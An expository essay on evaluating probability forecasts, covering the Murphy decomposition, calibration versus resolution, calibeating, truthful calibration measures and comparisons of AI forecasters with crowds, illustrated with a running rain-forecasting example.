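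The formula also works for forecasts of a quantity scored by squared error, with the variance of the quantity as the uncertainty. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, applied it to American professional forecasters' average forecasts of inflation and growth. These were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration and traced the drop in accuracy to lower resolution, so recalibrating them would not have helped.

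### Breaking the tie between Ann and Carl

Since it rains on half of all days in the running example, uncertainty is 0.25 for everyone.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration term | Expected Brier score | Best score after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Carl | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Dora | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

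Rain follows 70% of the time when Carl says 90% and 30% of the time when he says 10%. Both frequencies differ from the base rate by 0.2, which gives a resolution of 0.2² = 0.04. The frequencies also differ from his reports by 0.2, which gives a calibration term of 0.04. The two terms cancel, so he gets the same score as Ann, for whom both are zero.

Relabelling the reports distinguishes Carl from Ann. An evaluator who reads Carl's 90% as 70% and his 10% as 30% lowers his expected score to 0.21, the same as Ben's. Ann always reports 50%, so the evaluator can only replace it with another constant, which would make her expected score worse. Reading her 50% as 60%, for example, would raise it to 0.26.

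The lowest score that relabelling can achieve is uncertainty minus resolution, also called refinement. Lower refinement is better, although DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call the better informed of two calibrated forecasters "more refined". The best relabelling replaces each report with the frequency of the event after that report. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that this relabelling is best under every proper rule, so an evaluator can correct Carl's scale before choosing a rule to score him.

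In an earlier paper, *Calibeating* (2022), Foster and Hart write that refinement is evidence of expertise. A low refinement score over a long record is good evidence that the reports contain information. A high score is much weaker evidence that the forecaster has no information, because they may not have put everything they know into the reports.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the frequencies from past forecasts. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the best relabelled score calculated from a sample is too optimistic. The correction will also fail if circumstances change. If Carl's instrument deteriorated until it was right only 60% of the time, it would rain on 58% of the days when he reported 90%, so reading those reports as 70% would still overstate the chance of rain.

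### The same split for other scores

DeGroot and Fienberg split proper scores for two-outcome events into a calibration part and a refinement part. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) later extended Murphy's formula to every strictly proper score and to events with any finite number of outcomes.

His version uses the curve H and the divergence from the general form of a proper rule. H(q), which he calls the entropy, is the expected score of a forecaster who reports the correct probability q. The divergence d(r, q) is the extra expected score from reporting r instead.

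By these definitions, the expected score on days with the report r is H(q) + d(r, q), so over all days

expected score = average of H(q) + average of d(r, q).

Now consider someone who always reports the base rate b. On the same days, their expected score is H(q) + d(b, q). Over all days, it must average H(b), because b is the correct probability for someone who never distinguishes one day from another. The average of H(q) is therefore H(b) minus the average of d(b, q), and

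expected score = H(b) − average of d(b, q) + average of d(r, q).

The three terms are again uncertainty, resolution and calibration. The resolution and calibration terms cannot be negative, because reporting the wrong probability is never an advantage under a proper score.

With the logarithmic score, the uncertainty in the rain example is 0.693, Carl's resolution is 0.082 and his calibration term is 0.154. His overconfidence now worsens his score by more than his instrument improves it, so he does worse than Ann.

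Foster and Hart find that calibration depends less on the choice of scoring rule than refinement does. As a forecaster's calibration term under the Brier score approaches zero, it also approaches zero under every other proper rule whose scores have a finite limit. But changing the rule can reverse the refinement ranking of two perfectly calibrated forecasters. Ben and the fifth forecaster are a milder case, since they tie under the Brier score but not under the logarithmic score. Bröcker proves that such reversals can't happen if one forecaster is sufficient for the other, because the first then has at least as much resolution under any proper rule.

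### How misreporting appears in the terms

The discussion so far assumes honest reports, but the formula contains only reports and outcomes. If a forecaster misreports, the effect on the terms depends on whether the forecaster still gives different reports for different beliefs.

Suppose Ben works for the television station that pays a bonus of 0.2 times the reported chance of rain. His best response is to add ten percentage points, so he says 80% when he believes 70%, and 40% when he believes 30%. His reports still separate the same two groups of days, so his resolution stays at 0.04. The calibration term rises from zero to 0.01, which raises his expected score from 0.21 to 0.22. An evaluator would conclude that he slightly overestimates the chance of rain, and could correct for this without knowing about the bonus.

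Any distortion that gives each belief its own report leaves resolution unchanged, even one that reverses the scale. Pohle gives the example of a forecaster who knows as much as a well-informed colleague but gets the sign of every forecast wrong. If Dora did the equivalent, saying 10% on wet days and 90% on dry days, her resolution would still be 0.16, but her calibration term would be 0.64 and her expected score 0.73, almost three times as bad as Ann's.

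Reporting different beliefs as the same probability destroys information. If Ben says 50% every day, perhaps to avoid blame for a bold forecast, his resolution falls to zero. His calibration term is also zero, because it rains on half of all days. He now has the same record as Ann, and relabelling his forecasts cannot recover which days his instrument indicated rain.

Bröcker shows that a forecast that depends only on another forecast can't have more resolution than the original. The loss in resolution is the average divergence between the correct probabilities for the two forecasts. Here it is (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04, which is all the information Ben had.

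Some distortions affect both terms. With the fixed bonus for reports of at least 70%, a forecaster who believes 55% on some days and 65% equally often on others will report 70% on all of them. If these beliefs are correct, it will rain on 60% of those days. The misreporting raises the average score on those days by 0.0125, from 0.2375 to 0.25. The evaluator can remove 0.01 of this increase by reading 70% as 60%, but not the other 0.0025, because the reports no longer distinguish the two kinds of day.

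People may also lump different beliefs into one forecast without any reward for doing so. Yates found that participants in a forecasting study tended to report 50% when they felt they knew little about an event. But how much they thought they knew was only weakly related to how well their forecasts matched events. Some of them may therefore have discarded useful evidence by reporting 50%, though the reports alone could not show what that evidence was.

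### Finding out why the reports are wrong

Someone using the forecasts may not need to know the forecaster's motive. If Ben always adds ten points, a viewer can subtract them whether he is greedy or mistaken. His employer does need to know, because removing his bonus would help only if the bonus caused the error.

Murphy's terms can't settle this because they are the same for any two forecasters with the same record, such as Carl and a Ben who exaggerates to win a contest. Pohle lists three possible causes of low resolution: the forecaster overlooked useful evidence, never had it, or faced an event that nobody could predict much better. A fourth possible cause is that the forecaster concealed evidence.

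The station could cancel the bonus and see whether the reports change. If Ben is adding ten points because of the bonus, his reports should fall from 80% and 40% to 70% and 30%. Someone who sincerely believed 80% and 40% would have no reason to change. But over several months, a sincere forecaster might also lower their reports after seeing how often it rained. The station could rule this out by cancelling the bonus on randomly chosen days, telling the forecaster beforehand, and comparing the reports on those days with the rest.

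Reports that stay the same are harder to interpret. The forecaster may be sincere, may have another reason to exaggerate, such as wanting to look decisive, or may not have understood the change.

To find out whether someone who always says 50% is concealing evidence, the employer could start paying for a good Brier score. If the forecaster then began to distinguish wet days from dry ones, they might have known the difference all along, or the payment might have persuaded someone like Ann to buy an instrument. To tell which, the employer could announce the payment only after the forecaster had seen the day's evidence and had no time to collect more.

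Evidence from outside the record can also help. For example, someone at the Weather Channel helped Bickel and Kim trace the channel's miscalibrated forecasts to software.

### Sharpness or resolution?

Forecasters can't control uncertainty, so they can improve their expected score only by reducing miscalibration, increasing resolution, or both. Getting the best expected score therefore means jointly minimising miscalibration and maximising resolution, which Pohle calls the calibration-resolution principle.

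It generalises the influential principle, proposed by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues in 2007, that a good probabilistic forecast should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is, regardless of the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, reports close to 0% or 100% are sharp. Gneiting and colleagues did not specify exactly which kind of calibration the principle required. Pohle credits the proof to Tsyplakov (2011), who specified in *Evaluating Density Forecasts* that outcomes must follow each forecast with the probabilities it states, which is what calibration means here.

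The yes-or-no case shows why the principle works. If a forecaster is calibrated, r equals q on every occasion, and their expected Brier score is the average of r(1 − r). That average falls as the reports move towards the extremes, so among Ann, Ben and Dora, the sharper forecaster has the better expected score. Carl's reports are as sharp as Dora's, but the principle doesn't cover him because he is not calibrated. His resolution is the same as Ben's, as it should be, because he knows no more than Ben.

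Pohle thinks this limitation matters because real forecasters are seldom perfectly calibrated, and using more evidence may make their calibration worse. He imagines a quantity that is the sum of two independent random parts, each with a variance of 1. A forecaster who always predicts the average has an expected squared error of 2. Another forecaster has a noisy reading of one part and uses it, unadjusted, as the forecast. If the noise has a variance of 0.5, this forecaster's expected squared error is 1.5, but if the variance is 2, the error is 3, and ignoring the reading would be better. Moving each forecast towards the average by the right amount would reduce the error to 1.33 in the first case and 1.67 in the second. A rule that considers only perfectly calibrated forecasts cannot help a forecaster choose between the average and the raw reading.

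Pohle's principle follows from Murphy's formula without any further assumption about how forecasters behave. It doesn't mean that forecasters should pursue calibration and resolution separately, because evidence is worth using if it adds more to resolution than to the calibration term. Whether it does can depend on the scoring rule, as it does for Carl.

Pohle acknowledges that sharpness does have a practical advantage. Evaluators can measure it from the forecasts alone, but to measure resolution, they must estimate what happens after each kind of forecast. Estimating this is fairly easy when each forecast is a single probability and the record is long. It is much harder when each forecast is a whole distribution, such as a curve of possible inflation rates, because the same curve may never occur twice.

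## How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test

Suppose wet and dry days strictly alternate. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of those days. A forecaster who has noticed the pattern and says 100% for each wet day and 0% for each dry day is also perfectly calibrated. A calibration test gives them the same result, even though the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has 0, the best possible score. Calibration is still a tempting target because it is easy to explain to forecasters and to the people who use their forecasts.

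### When a lie improves the record

A forecaster can also improve their calibration by concealing what they know. Suppose a forecaster has said 50% on ten days, and it rained on seven of them. The forecaster knows that the next four days will be dry. If they honestly say 0% on those days, the calibration term for the whole record is (10/14) × (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.029. If they say 50% instead, it will have rained on 7 of the 14 days given that forecast, and the calibration term falls to zero.

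| Report on the four dry days | Calibration term | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (honest) | 0.029 | 0.179 |
| 50% (false) | 0 | 0.25 |

The lie replaces four perfect forecasts with four that score 0.25 each. It makes the forecaster look better calibrated, but someone planning a picnic loses the only useful forecasts of the fortnight.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld similarly argued in 1985 that a calibration score over a short record is improper, because it gives forecasters an incentive to ignore some of their evidence and report the more predictable frequency in a larger group of cases. Here the forecaster merges four days they understand with ten they don't.

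Seidenfeld thought that calibration over a long record gives no reason to prefer one consistent set of beliefs to another. This follows from Dawid's proof, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. A coherent Bayesian holds probabilities that obey the laws of probability and updates them by those laws as outcomes come in. Two such forecasters can disagree every day and each still be practically certain of passing a long calibration test.

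Dawid wrote that the theorem had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence. A coherent forecaster assigns zero probability in advance to a long, badly calibrated record, so they cannot treat such a record as evidence against their own beliefs. If Carl is certain that his instrument never errs, he can only attribute his bad record to luck.

### Calibration against any weather

A forecaster may expect to pass a calibration test, but no fixed method can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does. David Oakes proved this in 1985, and Dawid supplied a simple example. In it, an adversary who knows the forecaster's method controls the weather, making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, so the calibration term is at least 0.25.

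Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can overcome this adversary by randomising. The adversary may still know the method and the whole record, but must choose today's weather before the forecaster draws today's report. The forecaster can then bring the expected calibration term as close to zero as they like over a long enough record, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days. They need to know only their past reports and the weather that followed each one.

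Sergiu Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) gives a short proof that treats the problem as a game between the forecaster and the adversary. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the forecaster chooses each report from a finite list, such as 0%, 10%, 20%, up to 100%. Suppose first that the adversary must reveal their plan in advance, including the probabilities behind any random choices. Each morning the forecaster can work out the chance of rain and report the nearest number on the list. Over many days, the frequency of rain on days with the same report will be close to that report, so the forecaster can be nearly calibrated against any plan.

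John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that in a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain, a player who can randomise can guarantee as good an average result without seeing the opponent's plan as they could after seeing it. The forecaster therefore has a single randomised plan that achieves this guarantee against every adversary.

The minimax argument shows that such a plan exists, but not what to report each morning. Foster published an explicit procedure in 1999. In simplified form, for each report on the list, the forecaster keeps a tally of the number of wet days that followed it minus the number the report implied. If the tally for 40% is +2 and the tally for 50% is −1, the forecaster says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3.

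Rain would add 0.6 to the 40% tally, making it worse, or add 0.5 to the 50% tally, making it better. We can weight each change by its probability and by the size of the existing tally, because it matters more if a large error grows. The expected damage from rain is then

1/3 × 0.6 × 2 − 2/3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.067.

A dry day would improve the 40% tally by 0.4 or worsen the 50% tally by 0.5. The expected damage is

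2/3 × 0.5 × 1 − 1/3 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.067.

The two are equal, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one kind of weather over the other, apart from a small effect that fades as the record grows. A finer list of reports reduces the damage further. The forecaster can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring reports, or a single report whose tally is zero, because the tally for 0% can't be negative and the tally for 100% can't be positive.

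The guarantee is weak for short records. For yes-or-no events and a list of eleven possible reports, a version by Foster and Hart limits the expected calibration term after t days to 0.0025 + 11(ln t + 1)/t. This limit is 0.21 after a year, which is nearly useless, and 0.014 after 10,000 days, or about 27 years. It covers even the worst possible sequence of weather. On ordinary weather, a forecaster who knows only the base rate may do much better by repeating it.

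### Why other tests of experts fail too

A stricter pass-or-fail test doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator fixes any test in advance and applies it to the forecasts and outcomes of a set number of days. Suppose also that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can then also pass at least 95% of the time by randomising, whatever the outcomes are. As before, someone who knew the adversary's plan could pass, so by the minimax theorem there is a randomised plan that passes without that knowledge. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni, and Eran Shmaya, later extended the result to much wider classes of test.

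Sandroni's theorem applies only to tests that every true expert can pass. An evaluator could instead require an average Brier score below 0.1, which only Dora would meet in the running example. But if each day's rain were like the toss of a fair coin, even the best possible forecaster would fail.

An evaluator can avoid this difficulty by comparing two forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one forecaster knows the true probabilities, the evaluator can work out which one by comparing the probabilities each gave to the actual outcomes. The method works once the two forecasters' predictions have differed enough.

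*Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish an expert from an uninformed procedure. Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by their Brier score instead, because it reflects refinement as well as calibration.

### Calibeating

Foster and Hart ask whether a forecaster can become calibrated without losing expertise. They answer with a procedure called calibeating, which takes another forecaster's reports and achieves, in the long run, a Brier score at least as good as that forecaster's refinement score. It therefore beats the original forecaster by at least that forecaster's calibration term.

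In the simplest version, a listener only has to write down Carl's reports and whether it rained. Each time Carl gives a probability, such as 90%, the listener announces how often it has rained after his earlier reports of 90%. The listener's forecasts settle near 70% and 30%, and their average score approaches Ben's 0.21. An evaluator who relabels Carl's reports needs the record first, whereas this listener corrects each report as it comes and doesn't have to assume that the weather follows a stable pattern.

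Having to learn the frequencies from past outcomes makes the listener's score only slightly worse. On the jth occasion that Carl gives a particular report, the new outcome moves the running frequency by at most 1/j. Foster and Hart show that the listener's total score for that report therefore exceeds the best achievable in hindsight by at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, where n is the number of times Carl gave it. For Carl's two reports together, the excess averages less than 0.015 a day over 1,000 days.

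A listener can also calibeat several forecasters at once by keeping a separate tally for each combination of their reports. For example, Ben and the fifth forecaster, who sees the kind of day on one day in four, each score 0.21 alone. If those days are unrelated to Ben's errors, a listener who hears both could approach 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.21 = 0.18. This takes longer because the listener has more combinations to learn about.

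Calibeating improves the forecasts that reach the public, but it doesn't test the listener who does it. Everything the listener knows about the weather comes from Carl's reports.

### Which guarantees survive a change of scoring rule

These results use the Brier score, but a forecaster who is calibrated under it is also calibrated under every other proper rule with bounded scores. Foster and Hart (2026) prove this by showing that the calibration term under any such rule is at most a fixed multiple of the square root of the Brier calibration term.

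When people act on forecasts, each person's decisions generate a proper scoring rule. The calibration term under that rule equals the person's regret, which is how much better they could have done by replacing their response to each forecast with some other fixed response. Someone who acts on calibrated forecasts therefore has almost no regret in the long run, even if the forecaster knew nothing.

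Having no regret is a modest benefit. If the weather alternates and the forecast is 50% every day, the stallholder, who can pay £50 to prevent a £100 loss, faces an average cost of £50 a day. No other fixed response to that forecast would have cost less, but a forecaster who had noticed the pattern would have cut the cost to £25 a day.

Calibeating a forecaster under the Brier score does not guarantee calibeating them under another proper score. Foster and Hart give an example with ten days, five of them wet. One forecaster says 20% on five days and 80% on the other five. A second says 50% on six days, 100% on two and 0% on two. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, and so calibeats the first. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of p² + (1 − p)². If the penalty is one minus the average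 of this score, the second forecaster does slightly worse, with 0.1757 against 0.1754.

The second forecaster's 50% reports are right on average, but it stayed dry on every one of those days when the first forecaster said 20%. The second forecaster did not use the evidence in the first's reports. Foster and Hart solve this by requiring calibration on every combination of the two forecasters' reports. A procedure that achieves this calibeats the first forecaster under all bounded proper rules at once.

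The notebook method also works for any rule whose scores change gradually with the report, but it can fail if the scores jump. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry day, and the listener uses the notebook method on someone who always gives the same forecast. The listener then announces the overall frequency of rain so far, starting from 50%. This forecast is exactly 50% before each dry day and a little less before each wet one. A stallholder who buys protection at 50% or above therefore buys it on every dry day and never on a wet one. Their average cost is £75 a day, compared with £50 for buying protection every day or never.

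### How much common calibration measures reward misreporting

An evaluator may still want a separate measure of calibration, perhaps because the public treats the forecasts as actual probabilities. Since 2024, computer scientists have been studying whether such a measure can still give forecasters a reason to be honest.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) sets out three requirements for a calibration measure. A measure is complete if the average error of someone who reports the right probabilities goes to zero over a long record. It is sound if the average error of someone who is consistently wrong doesn't go to zero. It is truthful if, like a proper scoring rule, it gives forecasters no reason to misreport. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because Ben's average stays at 0.21 however long he forecasts.

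Haghtalab and colleagues show how far common calibration measures fall short with an example that divides time into blocks of three days. Rain on the first day depends on a fair coin, the second day is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the number of wet first days will typically differ from 50 by about four, and this chance difference counts as miscalibration.

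A strategic forecaster can remove the measured error. If the first day is wet, they say 50% again on the second day, which they know will be dry. If the first day is dry, they say 50% again on the third day, which they know will be wet. Exactly half of their 50% days are then wet, so the measured error is zero. Their average Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

The best-known calibration measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between each reported probability and how often the events given that probability happen. It can score an honest forecaster far worse than an uninformed one. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the events' probabilities all differ and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who honestly reports these probabilities never gives the same one twice, so the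 frequency for each report is either 0% or 100%, and the ECE is at least 0.33 however many events there are. Someone who says 50% every time has an expected ECE of only about 0.04 after 100 events.

Other measures, such as the smooth calibration error, avoid this extreme result by treating nearby reports as similar. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the smooth calibration error still rewards misreporting whenever the outcomes are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, conditions that cover more than contrived examples. An honest forecaster's total error grows with the square root of the number of days, whereas a strategic forecaster's can grow far more slowly.

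Hartline and colleagues found an even simpler way to exploit the existing measures, which is for a forecaster to replace every report with the average of all their reports. Whatever the outcomes, this doesn't increase the error under any measure the paper considers, and it reduces the error under many. Dora could therefore give up everything that distinguishes her from Ann without increasing her measured error.

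### A truthful measure for forecasts made all at once

Hartline and colleagues also built averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), the first calibration measure that is complete, sound and perfectly truthful. It applies when the forecaster submits all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes.

To calculate it, the evaluator takes each threshold between 0 and 1 and splits the forecasts into those below it and the rest. In each group, the evaluator adds up the differences between forecast and outcome and squares the sum. They add the two squares, divide by the square of the total number of forecasts, and average the result over all thresholds.

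The usual measures divide each group's error by the size of the group, so a forecaster can reduce the error due to chance by merging groups. ATB does not divide by group size. Its expected value is the error the reports would have if the true probabilities replaced the outcomes, plus an amount that depends only on the true probabilities. The first part is zero for an honest forecaster who knows those probabilities, and no forecaster can change the second.

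After 100 days of the running example, the expected ATB is 0.0009 for Dora, 0.0021 for Ben, 0.0025 for Ann and about 0.018 for Carl. Over a longer record, the first three figures shrink towards zero while Carl's approaches 0.016. ATB therefore separates Carl, who is miscalibrated, from the others and still ranks them by how much they know. But the reward for knowing more is too small to give a forecaster much reason to buy a barometer. For an ideal forecaster, the expected ATB is the expected Brier score divided by the number of days, so after 100 days Dora's advantage over Ann is 0.0016, compared with 0.16 under the Brier score.

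*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends perfectly truthful measures to events with more than two outcomes. It also finds that these measures rank forecasters more consistently than standard ones when the evaluator changes how finely to group the reports.

### Forecasts made one day at a time

ATB's guarantee doesn't cover a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast. In the 14-day example, a forecaster who commits to all 14 reports in advance would expect an ATB of 0.013 from honesty and 0.033 from saying 50% every day. A forecaster who instead sees the outcomes along the way knows, after rain on seven of the first ten days, that honesty will give 0.020 and that saying 50% on the remaining four dry days will give zero.

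Haghtalab and colleagues had already proposed a measure for forecasts made in sequence. The evaluator tosses a coin for each day to decide whether it counts, calculates the smooth calibration error on the days that do, and averages the result over all possible tosses. Forecasters can no longer reliably cancel a past deviation, because they can't tell which past days will count. An honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that anyone could achieve. A forecaster might still gain by lying, and the constant could be well above 1.

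Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, wanted a measure that would also protect people who act on the forecasts, by limiting how much worse they could do than if they had relied on the base rate. They prove that no complete measure can do this for every user and remain even approximately truthful in all situations. This is because a user's best action can change abruptly at a threshold, as the stallholder's does at 50%, so a very small change in a report can have a large effect. They also construct a measure that protects users and is approximately truthful if each day's probability varies a little at random, since the true probability then rarely falls right at a threshold.

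Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no calibration measure for forecasts made in sequence can be perfectly truthful and also meet their versions of soundness and completeness, even if the outcomes are independent. In their introductory example, rain depends on a fair coin for the first n days and is certain for the next n. With probability 1 in 2ⁿ, the first n days are all dry. An honest forecaster's record would then look badly wrong, because no rain followed any of the 50% forecasts. If the forecaster instead keeps saying 50% on the n days when rain is certain, the record looks perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of the 2n days. Someone who lies only in that case can expect a slightly lower error than someone who is always honest. This argument assumes that the order of the days doesn't affect the measure,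 but the full proof doesn't need that assumption.

The unavoidable gain is tiny, because the forecaster has to wait for such an unlikely record. This allows Gokul and colleagues to construct measures that are almost perfectly truthful. They take an existing measure, such as the smooth calibration error, and subtract an allowance for chance deviations, counting anything below the allowance as zero. They then add the average Brier score with a small weight. The allowance removes most of the benefit of cancelling chance deviations, and the Brier score gives the forecaster a reason to be honest despite the benefit that remains. Both the allowance and the weight shrink as the record grows, so the measure is still complete.

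With one choice of settings, both are 0.1 for a record of 10,000 days. If the proof already applies at that length, an honest forecaster's expected result is at most 1.21 times the best that any strategy could achieve. After a million days, this upper bound is indistinguishable from 1.

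## Telling missing information from unavoidable chance

Ann's expected Brier score is 0.25 and her resolution is zero. She would have the same record in a town where every day really had a 50% chance of rain and nobody could improve on a 50% forecast. So we can't tell from her record whether she lacks information or the weather is unpredictable. Murphy's uncertainty term doesn't help, because it depends only on the base rate, which is 50% in both towns.

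Computer programs that attach probabilities to their answers raise the same problem. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that a program with a Brier score of 0.15 could be giving the best possible probabilities for a partly random task, or poor ones for a task that is almost perfectly predictable.

### The three parts of an expected score

To separate ignorance from chance, an evaluator must first state which information counts as available. Let Q be the ideal forecast given all of that information, h the ideal forecast given only what the forecaster had, and r the report. On a day with a given Q, the expected Brier score is Q(1 − Q) + (r − Q)². The squared difference can be expanded as

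(r − Q)² = (r − h)² + (h − Q)² + 2(r − h)(h − Q).

The last term averages to zero. On all the days when the forecaster has the same evidence, h is by definition the average of Q, so h − Q averages to zero whatever the forecaster reports on the strength of that evidence. Over all days, therefore,

expected score = average of Q(1 − Q) + average of (h − Q)² + average of (r − h)²

or, in words,

expected score = unavoidable chance + information gap + reporting gap.

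Ye and colleagues prove a version of this for every strictly proper rule, with the rule's divergence in place of the squared differences. Their proof requires that the forecaster's evidence reveal nothing about the outcome beyond the stated information, and that the report reveal nothing beyond the evidence. A language model that had memorised an election result during training would break the second condition, because its report would reflect more than the articles it had read.

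In the running example, suppose the stated information is the kind of day, which Dora can see. When Ben says 70%, Q is 90% three times out of four and 10% otherwise, so his information gap is 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.12.

| Forecaster | Unavoidable chance | Information gap | Reporting gap | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.21 |
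| Carl | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Dora | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Ben, if he always says 50% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The last row shows the version of Ben who hides his instrument's readings. His score has the same three parts as Carl's, but relabelling recovers only Carl's 0.04.

How much chance is unavoidable depends on the stated information. If that information included a radar picture showing for certain whether it would rain, unavoidable chance would fall to zero and Dora's information gap would be 0.09. If it included only Ben's instrument, unavoidable chance would be 0.21 and Ann's information gap would be 0.04. The formula would then not apply to Dora, because she knows something outside that information.

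### What a better comparator proves

An evaluator rarely knows Q but may have a comparator, meaning a second forecaster or model that they believe is better informed. The comparator's expected score is also unavoidable chance plus two gaps, neither of which can be negative, so unavoidable chance is at most that score. If the comparator used only information that the first forecaster could have had, the first forecaster's two gaps add up to at least the first forecaster's expected score minus the comparator's.

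Ben scored 0.21, so at least 0.04 of Ann's 0.25 was avoidable. Dora's score shows that most of the remaining 0.21 wasn't chance either. Without Dora, an evaluator who found nobody better than Ben still couldn't conclude that the remaining 0.21 was all chance.

Carl is as good a comparator as Ben once the evaluator relabels Carl's reports, even though his original expected score is no better than Ann's. Relabelling the first forecaster's reports as well removes their calibration term, and any remaining difference is due to information missing from those reports. The forecaster may have had that information and concealed it.

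When everyone in a contest answers the same questions, each contestant can be compared with many others. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, note that each event with true probability p adds p(1 − p) to every contestant's expected score. Subtracting one contestant's expected score from another's removes this shared part and leaves the difference between their average squared errors in estimating p. Someone with a typical error of 15 percentage points can expect an average Brier score 0.0175 better than someone with a typical error of 20 points.

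Aldous and Bruss call it "a deep question" whether anyone can estimate a contestant's error on its own. Under one model, the spread of scores in a tournament gives a rough estimate for the best contestants, but they say the model's assumptions are hard to verify.

Ye and colleagues' experiments provide a real comparison. They trained one version of AlphaBet, their news-searching forecaster, on a single forecast date for each event and another on several dates. Both versions searched the same archive and could see only articles published by the forecast date. On 230 events from March to May 2026, the version trained on several dates had a multi-outcome Brier score of 0.626 and the other had 0.668, on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2.

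The difference was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead and only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The avoidable loss shown by comparison was therefore largest for long-range forecasts, where people would naturally blame chance for poor results.

### Testing whether a second forecast adds anything

A better average score could be due to luck. Evaluators usually check this with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. The evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's each day, then divides the average difference by its standard error, allowing for correlation between neighbouring days.

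When the weather goes the way Ben's forecast leans, he beats Ann by 0.16, and otherwise he loses by 0.24. His average advantage is 0.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. His expected advantage reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after about 84 days.

Holzmann and Eulert show that, given a long enough record, this test detects any additional information that changes the forecasts. The result requires that one forecaster know everything the other knows and that both be close to ideal, meaning that the total effect of their errors on the scores grows no faster than the square root of the number of forecasts. Carl's overconfidence worsens his score by an average of 0.04 a day, so its total effect grows in proportion to the number of days and breaks this condition. His expected advantage over Ann is zero however long the record, and the test provides no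 evidence that he has an instrument.

An encompassing regression avoids this by letting the evaluator reweight the forecasts. The evaluator fits

chance of rain = a + b × (first forecast) + c × (second forecast)

to the record. If c is zero, the second forecast adds nothing that this formula can use, and econometricians say that the first encompasses it. Ann's forecast never changes, so it can be merged with the constant a. Adding Carl's forecast then gives 0.25 + 0.5 × his report, which turns his 90% into 70% and his 10% into 30%. The weight of 0.5 is above zero because he has information, and below 1 because he overstates it.

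The regression can also show that two forecasters with equal scores know different things. Ben and the fifth forecaster, who sees which kind of day it is one day in four, both have an expected score of 0.21. If those days are unrelated to Ben's errors, the regression gives each forecaster a weight of 0.8, and the combined forecast has an expected score of 0.186. The best possible combination would have an expected score of 0.18.

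To find out what someone adds to a crowd, the evaluator can use the crowd's forecast as the first forecast and that person's as the second. Both must date from the same time, or the second may only reflect later news. If the crowd's probabilities are miscalibrated in a way that a straight line can't correct, the second forecast may receive some weight for correcting them, even if it contains no new information. Recalibrating the crowd's forecast first reduces this risk.

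Ye and colleagues compare each model's logarithmic score with the crowd's on the same date. On average, AlphaBet did worse than the crowd by 0.399, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, did worse by 0.364. These deficits suggest that much of the models' loss was avoidable, if what the crowd knew counts as available to the models. Some members of the crowd may have known things that were not in the news archive. The models may still have had something to add, because a direct comparison can miss useful information, as it does with Carl.

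### Later forecasts of the same event

When someone forecasts the same event more than once, their later forecasts can be compared with their earlier ones. If two such forecasts are both ideal, and the forecaster has forgotten nothing in between, the expected Brier score improves from the first to the second by the average squared change in the forecast.

Suppose Ben consults his instrument in the evening and sees the next morning what kind of day it is. After an evening forecast of 70%, he raises it to 90% three times out of four and lowers it to 10% otherwise. The average squared revision is 0.12, which is exactly his information gap from the evening before. An evaluator could calculate that gap from the revisions without waiting to see whether it rained.

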